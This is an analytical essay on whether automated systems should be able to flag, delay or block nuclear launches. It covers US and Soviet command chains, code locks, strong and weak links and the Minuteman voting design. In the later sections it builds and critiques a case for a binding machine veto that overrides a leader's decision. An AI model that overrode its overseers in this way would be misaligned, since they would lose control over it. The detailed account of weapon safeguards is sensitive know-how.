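# Automated systems that can delay or block nuclear use but never start it

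## What an automated veto is and where it could sit in the chain of command

Veto-only automation is an arrangement for nuclear command in which an automated system may flag, delay or block the use of nuclear weapons but cannot order or start it. Most public argument about machines and nuclear weapons concerns the power to launch. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, sees a growing international consensus on that issue that artificial intelligence (AI) must never replace human judgement (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). There is much less agreement on whether a machine should be able to stop a launch. People drawn to the idea worry about false alarms and about leaders who might act rashly. Some opponents want people to keep the power to stop a launch as well as the power to start one, and others expect that a deterrent a computer can halt would embolden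 an adversary.

Any such system would have to fit into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that carry warnings up to a leader and orders down to the forces. According to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US version has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

### One warning and one order

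If a missile lifted off from a silo in Russia, infrared satellites would detect the launch within minutes, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track the missile in mid-flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). An assessment system collates the reports and judges whether an attack is under way. It relies on what the military calls dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service defines as using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Sunlight that fools a satellite, for example, should not affect a radar.

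If assessment doesn't rule out the warning, officers convene a series of conferences over secure links. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, early conferences assess the warning data, a missile attack conference coordinates the response as the evidence strengthens, and an execution conference oversees the sending of orders. The president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces) take part. A false warning can be caught at this stage. In 1979 a training-tape error at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, led to a threat assessment conference, but the process went no further.

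The president then decides alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), he does not need the agreement of his military advisers or Congress, and the advisers must transmit and carry out his order. He chooses from prepared options and proves his identity with codes on a card he carries. The Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, turns the decision into an emergency action message, which is a short encrypted order. The message goes out by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines.

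Crews check the message against sealed codes issued to them beforehand. Two people must independently confirm it and act, and most US weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that open only to an authorised code. Commanders can still recall a bomber after these steps, but they cannot disable an intercontinental missile after launch, so a machine meant to stop one must act before then. The launch sequence may have to fit within the 15 to 30 minutes of warning that Hays gives for an intercontinental attack.

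### Positive and negative control

Positive control is the assurance that forces will carry out a valid order to use nuclear weapons, and negative control is the assurance that nobody will use them without one. American officials call the pair the "always/never" requirement, and Cortino and Murphy describe it as a balance between two opposing outcomes.

The two-person rule shows how a safeguard against unauthorised launches can also make valid orders more likely to fail. Suppose each of two crew members has a 95% chance of being alive, at the post and willing to obey, and a 1% chance of acting without a valid order, out of malice or confusion. (These figures are invented and treat the two people as independent.) If either could launch alone, a valid order would succeed 99.75% of the time, and the chance of an unauthorised launch would be about 2%. Requiring both cuts the chance of an unauthorised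 launch to 0.01%, but it also cuts the success rate of valid orders to 90.25%.

A machine with the power to stop adds one more party whose consent the launch requires. Let *p* be the chance that a valid order reaches the weapons without the machine, and *q* the chance that an unauthorised one does. Now add a machine that wrongly stops a share *w* of the valid orders that would otherwise have got through (wrongful vetoes) and lets through a share *m* of the unauthorised ones (missed vetoes). The two chances become:

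- valid order carried out: *p*(1 − *w*)
- unauthorised order carried out: *qm*

Neither probability can rise. The machine reduces positive control by *pw* and improves negative control by *q*(1 − *m*). Judging whether that trade is a good one would require knowing how often each sort of order arises and how bad each failure would be. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way when the machine is present, which is doubtful. Even *p* is not public. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a STRATCOM instruction on testing, the overall probability of achieving positive control is unknown, and the quantitative test data remain classified.

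The definitions leave a gap that matters a good deal for a veto. A president who orders a launch because he believes a false alarm has given a valid order, and every code will match, so negative control in its strict sense has not failed.

### Warning check and order check

Because of that gap, we should distinguish two places where a machine could sit. A warning check automatically tests an attack warning before a leader decides, and an order check automatically tests a launch order after the leader decides but before the weapons are launched.

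A warning check deals with a question of fact, whether missiles are on their way. Dual phenomenology is already a check of this sort, and people apply another in the conferences. The check's importance depends on when the country plans to retaliate. Under launch on warning, the forces fire after sensors report an attack and before its warheads arrive, so a false report could start a war. A country that waits for the first detonations, or rides out the whole attack, has stronger evidence by the time it acts. Hays writes that the United States deliberately leaves open which of these it would do. A warning check does not apply to a launch that no warning prompted, such as a first strike ordered by a president.

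An order check would catch that case in principle, but the check could take several forms. The machine might test whether the message is authentic, which the sealed codes do now. It might compare the order with the evidence, and object to a retaliatory strike when no sensor has detected an attack. Or it might judge whether the order is lawful or sane. Only the test of authenticity fits easily into the present US system, because a machine that blocked an authenticated order on other grounds would have a power that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs does not.

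How deep the conflict goes depends on where the president's authority comes from, and sources disagree about that. The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in his constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, first written down in 1948. If the authority is mostly policy, a president could accept an order check by directive, and a successor could withdraw it just as easily. Congress might be unable to impose a check at all if the authority is constitutional. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 already lists the validation of messages from command authorities among the safeguards that AI should not compromise.

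### Five grades of authority

"Veto" covers a range of powers, listed below from weakest to strongest. The open literature contains proposals for advisory systems but, it seems, no worked-out design for a binding AI veto, so the list is based on what a machine could do to a warning or an order in transit.

| Grade | What the machine does | Who can lift it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Attaches an alert | Nobody needs to | The process continues |
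| Timed hold | Freezes the process for a set period | The clock, or a named officer sooner | Depends on the design: it resumes or lapses |
| Demand for reconfirmation | Asks the sender to repeat or confirm | The sender, or a lawful successor | The order or warning normally lapses |
| Soft stop | Halts the process | The operator on the spot | The order or warning goes no further |
| Hard stop | Halts the process | Nobody, or only a separate authority | The order or warning goes no further |

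The last column matters as much as the name of the grade. If a ten-minute hold on a launch order expires into cancellation, the launch can proceed only if the president, or someone with his authority, is still alive and in contact after ten minutes. An attacker could turn the delay into a veto by killing him or cutting the link during the hold. If the hold expires into launch, a president who learns that the warning was false cannot cancel the order if his line has gone dead.

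If a hold expires into launch after the crew have already turned their keys, a timer running out releases the weapon. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the machine can never start a launch. A stricter design would return the order to the crew when the hold ends and require them to act again. Nuclear forces have already had to decide what crews should do when they hear nothing. British submarine captains carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use if all communications are lost, and Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines operate under similar orders.

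A demand for reconfirmation guards against a forged or garbled message, and perhaps against an order given in a moment of panic. It does little to stop a leader who is sincerely mistaken, because he will confirm the order. That changes if the confirmation must come from a second person, who can then block the order by withholding it.

A soft stop leaves the decision to the operator, typically a watch officer for a warning and a launch crew for an order, so it works only if the operator is willing to respect it. The operator cannot override a hard stop. If a separate authority can lift it, that authority shares in the launch decision because it can also refuse to do so. If nobody can lift it, the people who wrote and tested the software have the final say over whether weapons are launched.

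The designer also has to specify what happens when the machine fails. A checker that lets every order through when it loses power protects positive control, but an enemy or a rogue insider can defeat it by cutting its power. If it instead blocks every order when it loses power, an enemy can disarm the force without hitting any missiles.

### Fixed rules and learned judgement

Any of these grades could rest on a fixed rule, such as "hold any attack warning that only one kind of sensor supports." Automation of this general sort is as old as NC3. Hays recounts how computers processed air-defence radar data in the 1950s, how missile-warning radars later filtered cluttered returns automatically, and how satellites of the 1970s picked out rocket plumes by their infrared signature. Engineers can list in advance the cases in which a fixed rule will stop the process, and testers can try each one.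 But the rule can fail in cases nobody listed. For example, if the enemy first destroys the radars, the rule above will hold a true warning.

A machine-learned system learns its criteria from examples. It might combine dozens of weak signals and recognise that a radar is silent because something has hit it. But nobody can list in advance everything it will block, which conflicts with how the US military approves nuclear equipment. Hays describes certification as meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended, even under attack, and he leaves open how anyone could give that assurance once machine learning helps to combine the sensor data. A mixed design could use a learned model to produce a score and a fixed rule to determine the response. The rule would be easy to inspect, but errors in the score would still affect the veto.

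### AI in NC3 in 2026

Public accounts differ on how much AI is already in these systems, probably mostly because they use the word "AI" differently. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors, and Mishra and Reiner, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say that AI has been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Some writers count older signal-processing software as AI, while Shanahan's worries are about language models, autonomous agents and other recent systems.

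The American position on those newer systems is cautious. Hays reports that STRATCOM is exploring AI to speed up human decisions, and that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points. Scharre and Depp (2026) say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on NC3 cybersecurity continues. The hardware is also changing. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernise NC3 from 2025 through 2034, so many design choices are presumably still open.

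No state appears to have announced an automated veto of the kind defined above, though the evidence is indirect. Shanahan's statement would rule one out, but it is a year old and he was not looking for vetoes in particular. The US directives that govern the certification of NC3 systems are classified. Hays comes closest to the idea, suggesting that AI might improve authentication and anomaly detection at the final arming stage. He does not propose that software should block an order, and he warns in the same passage that an enemy might corrupt or spoof software that controls arming. His table of risks has no entry for a machine that withholds a launch. It ranges from flagging anomalies for operators, in the lowest band, to AI-directed strikes without human authorisation, in the highest.

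## Devices that already stop a nuclear launch but cannot start one

No state has announced an automated veto, but for more than half a century nuclear forces have used simpler devices that can block a launch or explosion but cannot start one. For example, a safety switch inside a warhead can prevent an explosion, and a code lock on a missile can block a launch command. Published histories of these devices describe what stops the weapon, who can release it and what can go wrong.

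### Strong links and weak links

Crews kept early American bombs safe by storing a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon and inserting it at the last moment, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that this became impractical once the risk of a surprise attack grew and weapons had to be ready at once. Designers then had to rely on safety devices inside the assembled weapon.

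In the 1950s those devices were mostly switches that kept an air gap between the firing signal and the critical parts. A motor running on the aircraft's 28-volt supply closed most of them. Others drew their energy from the flight, for example from a missile's acceleration, so a warhead in a bunker would stay inert. Designers also assumed that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud and that solder melting in a fire would break the circuit, but some of these assumptions had no technical basis. A fire could ruin the insulation and put 28 volts across the switch that had to stay open.

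A sensor that measures only a bomb's fall cannot distinguish a bomb that a crew drops on purpose from one that falls out of a wrecked aircraft, because both fall in much the same way. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from it. One came down under its parachute with little damage, while the other fell free and broke apart on impact. Neither exploded, but Plummer and Greenwood list Goldsboro among the accidents that exposed weapons to conditions like those of real use.

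To prevent accidental detonation, designers required a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. In enhanced nuclear detonation safety, a barrier around the parts needed for a nuclear explosion keeps out electrical and other energy. Strong links are rugged mechanical gates in that barrier. A weapon typically has two, each opened by its own pattern of pulses. The first generation paired one for human intent with one for the weapon's trajectory. Sandia Lab News (2013), the Sandia weapons laboratory's newspaper, shows engineers inspecting launch accelerometers as part of the laboratory's strong-link work.

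To open a strong link, two separate drivers must move its mechanism in a set order, often 24 steps long. If the driver for each step were chosen at random, the chance of producing the right order would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. Most strong links allow only one attempt. After a wrong step, the mechanism locks, and further pulses cannot advance or reset it.

No barrier survives every fire, so the weapon also contains weak links, which are parts that it needs in order to explode and that fail early in an accident. A common one is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. In a jet-fuel fire, the capacitor should melt before the strong links or the barrier fail, which disables the weapon without any human decision. After that, even the signal that opens the strong links cannot make the weapon explode unless someone repairs the capacitor.

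Both parts can fail. In the first generation, the capacitor was not always beside the strong link, so a local hot spot could damage the strong link first. A strong link that jammed during a real attack would instead make the weapon a dud. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. That record is weak evidence that strong links work, because the first generation dates only from the early 1970s and the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had none in 1998.

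### Permissive action links

Strong links offer little protection against someone who has the weapon and knows how to send the signals. A permissive action link (PAL), which is a code lock, deals with that threat. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). According to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), the original motive was control over allies, and the lock was first called a "Prohibited Action Link".

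A permissive action link (PAL) needs two codes, entered together or close together, so that no one person can arm the weapon, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. The weapon is locked by default, so the PAL can block its use without first detecting a problem. The device checks only whether the codes are right, and people higher in the chain of command decide whether to send them. Anyone who has the codes can unlock the weapon, so the lock gives no protection once the codes spread too widely. It also blocks a valid order if the people who hold the codes die or lose contact.

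The Minuteman, the American land-based missile, has a related lock in its launch centres, but its history shows that a lock achieves little when the crews already have the code. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, says that until 1977 the code that enabled the missiles was eight zeros, already set on a panel in front of the crew. The Air Force told Congress that it never used such a code. Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and a declassified history by Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the missile force. The passage he quotes from the history doesn't mention zeros, but it says SAC had to remove the enable code from the launch centres to end their independent ability to launch. This supports Blair's more important claim that the crews had the code, whatever its digits were.

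After 1977, crews received the code only as part of a launch order. According to Blair, SAC made the change to save money on crews and let one officer sleep on duty, which meant relaxing the two-person rule. The lock compensated for the looser rule, so it replaced part of a human safeguard instead of adding to it.

A correct code also may not show that the president ordered a launch. During the Cold War, presidents gave senior officers authority to launch if an attack cut them off from the country's leaders. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, writes that the codes needed for a valid order were dispersed throughout the military, and that launch officers like him could not have known whether an order came from the president or an unauthorised sender. He says the Clinton administration withdrew the delegated authority around 1993 but did not collect the codes.

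### Votes and inhibit commands in the Minuteman force

A Minuteman launch normally requires two votes, one from an underground launch centre and a second from another centre or an airborne command post. Five centres, each with a crew of two, share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. To cast a centre's vote, both officers must turn their keys at the same moment after enabling the missiles. At one centre, Delta One, the switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service, which is too far for one person to reach both.

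A centre can also try to stop a launch by sending an inhibit command. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an official Air Force account, several other centres can override a centre that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. Of the American devices, the inhibit command is the closest to an ordinary veto, because a crew uses it to stop a launch that others have begun, while a lock simply stays shut.

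In 1961, before the first Minuteman missiles went on alert, a committee under James Fletcher found a dangerous flaw in the early design. According to its *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), if one centre voted to launch and a second inhibited it, the launch would stop, but the missiles would then fire on a single vote from a third centre, which would normally have needed a partner. Somebody would have to act at every silo to restore the normal state, and some centres might not know about the problem. The committee expected that crews would by then be "quite trigger happy" and that one disturbed officer could act effectively.

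It recommended that an inhibit should automatically reset the system after a short delay, with logic to prevent one officer from blocking launches permanently. In the Boeing/Bower system, one of the designs it compared, a timer would return the silos to normal alert five minutes after a lone launch vote. A timer could also do the opposite, letting one crew's vote launch the missiles unless another centre inhibited it in time. Minuteman has had a single-vote capability as a back-up, but official accounts don't make clear which kind of timer, if any, governs it.

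The committee also considered posting an officer beside every silo with a switch that cut power to the igniter and the silo door. The officer could have prevented a launch but not carried one out alone. The Air Force's missile developers objected that the extra staff would double operating costs over five years, and that people would relax other precautions once they felt protected. The committee dismissed the second objection as a matter of training and procedure. In 1977, however, SAC relied on a better lock to let crew members sleep, which suggests that the objection had some merit.

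Instead, the committee recommended a separate enabling network with switches in the launch centres. Its engineers described the switch as "fail-enabled", which presumably meant a broken switch would leave the missile able to launch. If so, the designers chose to preserve positive control when the safeguard failed.

Voting gives little protection against faults in the equipment that receives the votes. The engineers estimated that a random electrical signal would probably match one critical decoder's code within about 15 hours. The decoder had 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) possible codes, but it reset itself after each error and could test roughly ten sequences a second. A strong link that locks after one error avoids this weakness. Crews had crude remedies for some other faults. Blair quotes a 1962 manual that told them to respond to one alarm by calibrating the missile, which would prevent an accidental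 launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, he says, all SAC could do was send a team to park a truck on the silo lid, hoping that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

An inhibit command also needs a working link to the missiles. In October 2010 a fault disrupted communication between all five centres of a squadron in Wyoming and their 50 missiles, and would presumably have made it hard to get an inhibit command through. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the fault. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports the Air Force's assurance that the public was never in danger.

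Crews must send the missiles a stand-down message every six hours. If they do not respond to the prompt within ten minutes, the missiles begin monitoring for signals from an airborne command post, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains. Failing to respond removes the local crew from the sequence but does not cause a launch, which still requires a valid code from outside.

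### Soviet codes and the question of a cancel command

Soviet forces at first relied on procedure. According to Podvig (2025), units compared the authorisation codes in an order with codes that the General Staff, the top military command, had distributed in advance. The weapons had no blocking devices like PALs until much later. Crews could use the codes to check that an order was genuine, but the codes could not physically stop them from acting without one.

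The later arrangement was stricter. According to Blair's paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, Russian missile crews normally need unlock codes held by the General Staff. Senior officers decide whether to lift the block, and do so by sending the code. The abstract of Blair's *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (1993) describes Soviet control as generally tighter than American control. But the paper for the commission also cites a CIA warning that the codes might be fairly widely distributed among alternative command centres, and that some submarine crews might be able to launch on their own. Neglect was a further danger after the Soviet collapse. Blair's *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) reported that even the nuclear briefcases of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff were falling into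 disrepair.

A stronger but unconfirmed claim, sometimes linked with Blair's work, is that Soviet headquarters could send a command to block or cancel a launch that a crew had started without authority. Such a command would be a close precedent for an order check because it would act on a launch already under way. Senior officers would decide when to send it, and it would fail if it did not reach the missile in time. The withheld code is the better-documented safeguard.

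A device that can only withhold permission to launch does not prevent somebody from building another machine that grants it. A missile's lock, for example, checks the code, whoever or whatever sends it. Blair (1993) described a Soviet back-up system, usually called Perimeter, that would react to nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff by forming a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and passing it to rockets that would broadcast it to the missile fields. In his account, a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. The War Zone summarises later work by the journalist David Hoffman, in which three duty officers in a bunker would make the final decision. The missiles' locks would accept a valid code in either case.

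### Testing a condition and judging a situation

The devices differ in how far they depend on people.

| Device | What stops the weapon | Who or what decides | Who can lift the stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link | The correct signal has not arrived | The mechanism | Whoever can supply the signal | It jams, or heat damages it too soon |
| Weak link | Heat or other damage | The material of the part | Nobody, short of a repair | It outlasts the strong link |
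| PAL | The codes have not arrived | The people who hold the codes | Anyone with the codes | The codes spread, or never arrive |
| Minuteman inhibit | A command from another centre | The crew there | Several other centres together | The link breaks; in the 1961 design, an earlier vote stayed active |
| Soviet unlock code | The General Staff has not sent the code | Senior officers | The General Staff | Poor upkeep, or codes held too widely |

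A device can clearly be given the power to stop a launch without the power to start one, but these devices are a poor guide to how well an AI veto would work. Each tests for something its designers could specify in advance, such as a pattern of pulses, a temperature, a code or a vote. An AI with a veto would have to judge whether a warning was true or an order was sound, and nobody can write a complete test for either.

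Strong links show how much easier it is to block an accidental detonation than to recognize a real attack. Engineers required a signal that accidents do not produce, so the bomb does not have to distinguish a deliberate drop from an accident. This principle is called incompatibility, which Sandia National Laboratories defines as using energy or information "that will not be duplicated inadvertently". It works because engineers designed both the strong link and the signal that unlocks it. Designers of a warning system cannot choose the signals that an enemy attack will produce, and a false alarm is dangerous because it resembles an attack.

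Codes don't stop a mistaken order either. In Russia, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the General Staff holds the unlock codes, and its central command post receives the missile attack warning. If a false warning convinced the people in charge, they would open the locks in the normal way.

So far, people have had to judge informally whether an order is sound. Blair recounts that during the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Pentagon to contact him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order from President Nixon. Schlesinger had no formal role in confirming such an order, and he was responding to a political situation that no code or sensor could have detected.

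The two kinds of device also need different kinds of testing. Strong links have stayed mechanical because their behaviour is predictable, and an independent group with its own funding reviews each design. Plummer and Greenwood say that engineers can verify the safety of such a system without precisely defining the accident it might meet. They cannot verify a model that judges warnings in this way, because its error rate depends on which attacks and false alarms it encounters. Designers can misjudge even simple hardware. The Fletcher Committee thought that the tiny launch probabilities quoted for Minuteman had very little meaning, because the chance that engineers had overlooked the worst failure was much higher. Decades later, Blair (2007) found that the actual protection against unauthorised launch in both countries could not be estimated precisely, although both imposed very strict safeguards.

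The boundary between testing a condition and judging a situation isn't perfectly sharp. An accelerometer detects flight, which is only indirect evidence that someone launched the missile on purpose. The single-sensor rule described earlier also tests a condition. These tests differ in how closely the condition matches what the designers care about. If officers guard the codes well, a correct code is strong evidence of authority, whereas agreement between sensors is weaker evidence of an attack.

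## The case for giving machines the power to delay or block

Locks and codes do not stop a leader who gives a valid order because he believes a false alarm. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes an algorithm to help in that situation. During an alert, it would show decision-makers evidence that no attack is under way.

Sankaran distinguishes two kinds of stress on the people who handle a nuclear warning. Practical stress comes from too much information, too little time and confusion. Moral stress comes from the scale of the possible killing, and especially from the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. He thinks engineers have already done most of what they can to reduce practical stress. In the 1950s they built SAGE, a computer network that tracked Soviet bombers, and today's warning system sorts satellite and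 radar data before senior people see any of it. More AI might make this slightly faster, but it would not relieve the fear of a mistake. Sankaran also quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the system leaves the leader "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

Sankaran models the proposal on two officers who showed restraint in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, reported an alert as false, largely on a gut feeling. Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended against raising US readiness when Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. A later government review called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Sankaran wants an algorithm to give people in their position evidence so that they don't have to rely on instinct.

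The Perroots case fits the proposal less well than the Petrov case. The Soviet activity was real, so a test for false sensor data would not have ruled it out. Perroots needed to know the intentions behind the Soviet alert.

Sankaran would train the algorithm on past false alerts and warning failures so that it could quickly test a new alert against benchmarks. But there have been few such failures, and Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, say that designers would have to add carefully constructed simulations. They note that sensor data exist on missile launches. No data exist on a real nuclear attack, however, so the algorithm would have no true alarms to compare with the few false ones.

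It's also unclear whether Sankaran's algorithm would assess whether an alarm is false or always present a case that it is. If it always presented that case, its evidence would help a leader only if the case were visibly weaker during a real attack. It might still be useful as a reminder to look for other explanations, but with a veto it would block every retaliation. Sankaran doesn't give it a veto. It would recommend restraint, and the leader could ignore it.

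### Trusted advisers and extra time

Sankaran started from the "trusted adviser" that Geist and Lohn (2018) described in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The study grew out of three workshops in 2017, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers tried to look ahead to 2040. The adviser would not be connected to the launchers and would only advise people on escalation. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human, and that commanders would then probably trust it at least as much as their human advisers. They offered this as an illustration, not a recommendation, and warned that the trust might be unjustified.

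Geist and Lohn thought more reliable warning could reduce the danger that launch on warning creates. They expected the greatest danger just after an AI first took on a new task, but thought that in the long run a fallible system would be stabilising if it made fewer errors than people.

Depp and Scharre (2024) think that AI, if properly implemented, could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that it could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Hruby and Miller consider AI decision support relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, though they reject automated retaliation. These arguments support using AI to provide better information, which doesn't require a machine that can delay or block nuclear use.

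Giving a machine the power to delay or block a launch would make deception more dangerous. Geist and Lohn describe an enemy who believes he has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI will classify as safe while the missiles are on their way. If the AI only advises, officers can look at the radar tracks and disagree with it. If its classification blocks the launch, the enemy needs to fool only the machine. In a companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), Lohn and Geist judged AI far from ready to help steer a conflict. AI has advanced a great deal since, so that judgement may be out of date. But they also warned that an adversary who controls some of an AI's inputs can trick it, and greater skill at ordinary tasks does not remove that danger.

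Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that if machines shorten the launch process, leaders have longer to weigh an ambiguous warning. However, fewer steps may also mean fewer safeguards. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Both could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds, and Horowitz and colleagues think this speed helped to make leaders comfortable with the change. Former Soviet officers gave a similar reason for Perimeter, the back-up launch system. They said it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation was certain, so that the leaders would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning.

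These machines let leaders wait longer by making a launch faster or more certain, while a veto adds a step. But a designer could combine the two. If faster communications saved three minutes, the designer could use them for an automatic three-minute hold and leave the president as much time to decide as he has now. Whether the president should get those minutes instead is a separate question.

### Lin's criteria applied to a veto

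Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky. He doesn't apply them to a veto. He says they can't be measured on a common scale, so policymakers should ask how many of them an application meets.

A veto fails the condition that the stakes should be low, because a wrongful veto could leave a country unable to respond to a real attack. Lin's example of a low-stakes use is predictive maintenance, where errors cause minor inconvenience. The stakes depend on the machine's authority, though, and if it can only flag a concern, a mistake may only take up some of someone's attention.

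Lin also favours uses with a commercial counterpart, because military engineers can learn from it. Banks provide one when they freeze a suspicious card payment until the customer confirms it, but a bank handles a huge number of payments and soon hears about its mistakes. The consequences of failure are more comparable for a power reactor that shuts down automatically when its readings pass a limit. But engineers can treat shutdown as the safe state for a reactor, which nobody can assume for a nuclear force under attack.

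People should also have enough time to review the AI's output. Under launch on warning they would have minutes at best, so a veto on retaliation fails this condition. A check on a first strike is more likely to meet it, because if no missiles are on their way, officers may have hours to decide whether the machine was right to stop the order.

The machine's output should be testable against a clear ground truth. Whether missiles are coming is a question of fact, but officers may not be certain of the answer until warheads land or fail to land. Lin uses the training-tape error of 1979 to show how an AI could go wrong. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data of a real attack, so he thinks an AI combining those data would almost certainly have reported one. Recognising the mistake required looking beyond those data. A person could have done that, and a checker with its own connection to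 the radars might have too, since the tape was in a command computer and not in the radars. A machine that tested whether an order was sane would be harder to check, because no agreed answer exists even afterwards. Lin considers AI poorly suited to subjective judgements such as assessing intent.

A veto can be more separable, meaning that the rest of the system still works if the AI fails. Engineers could build a flag or a soft stop so that operators can carry on without it. This would be harder with a hard stop, because anyone able to switch it off after a failure could also disable it while it was working.

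Lin's last condition is that people should be able to limit the damage from a failure. If the machine misses a bad order, the codes and crews are still in place. If it wrongly holds a good order, an officer can release it or the president can repeat it, if they are alive and in contact. Lin also wants independent safeguards against an AI's worst mistakes. A veto could guard against mistakes by an AI elsewhere in the warning process, but not if both relied on the same corrupted data.

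By this measure, it is reasonable to use AI to flag a warning but not to impose a hard stop on retaliation. Lin is more positive about AI that controls access to weapons. Such a system might flag worrying information about staff for human review, or help to recognise authorised people by their gait. A door that stays shut when the system fails to recognise someone has a small power to block, and shutting out a genuine crew member during an attack could have an effect similar to a wrongful veto. Lin does not extend the idea to launch orders.

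### From advice to a binding stop

No published author appears to have proposed a binding machine veto over nuclear launch. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) does argue that a veto must bind, but it is about institutions that would veto dangerous uses of AI. Drawing on nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, it concludes that recommendations and voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors". By combining this with the worries about false alarms, we can construct an argument for a binding machine veto:

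1. Launching on a false alarm does much more harm than failing to answer a real attack.
2. People can reverse a delay by releasing the order.
3. Nobody can reverse a launch.
4. A leader under pressure may ignore advice.
5. So when the evidence is in doubt, a machine should be able to halt a launch even if the leader objects.

The point about unequal harms can be made more exact. Let *L* be the harm of launching on a false alarm, *D* the harm of stopping the response to a real attack, and *r* the probability that the attack is real. Stopping does less expected harm than launching when

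(1 − *r*)*L* > *rD*, or equivalently *r* < *L*/(*L* + *D*).

If *L* is 20 times *D*, the machine should stop the launch unless the attack is more than about 95% likely to be real. A short delay should usually do less harm than a permanent stop, so *D* is smaller and the machine should allow an immediate launch only if the attack is even more likely to be real.

The claim that the harms are unequal is persuasive if we consider only the moment of decision. Retaliation cannot bring back the dead, while a launch on a false alarm could start a nuclear war. But *D* should also include any attacks that the veto encourages, and governments weigh the two errors differently. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. They trace the Chinese fear to weak early warning and improving American weapons.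 A country whose forces could survive a first strike loses less by waiting, so it could accept a veto more easily. It also needs one less, because it is under less pressure to launch on warning.

The claim that delay is reversible holds only while the forces, the leader and the communication links between them survive, and it supports a timed hold better than a hard stop. A country may also be able to gain time without a machine. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would face less danger from a false warning, because it would not have to launch those missiles before they were destroyed. He takes no position on whether to give them up.

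Commanders can recall bombers after takeoff but not missiles after launch, so this argument gives less reason to stop bombers from taking off.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that advice would not be enough. Binding power matters only when the leader orders a launch that the machine would block. Suppose this happens 100 times and the leader is right in 90 of them. If *L* is still 20 times *D*, a binding veto comes out ahead, because the harm avoided by preventing ten mistaken launches outweighs the harm done by blocking 90 justified ones. Few commanders would accept a machine with that record. The result also depends almost entirely on the ratio of *L* to *D*, which nobody knows how to measure.

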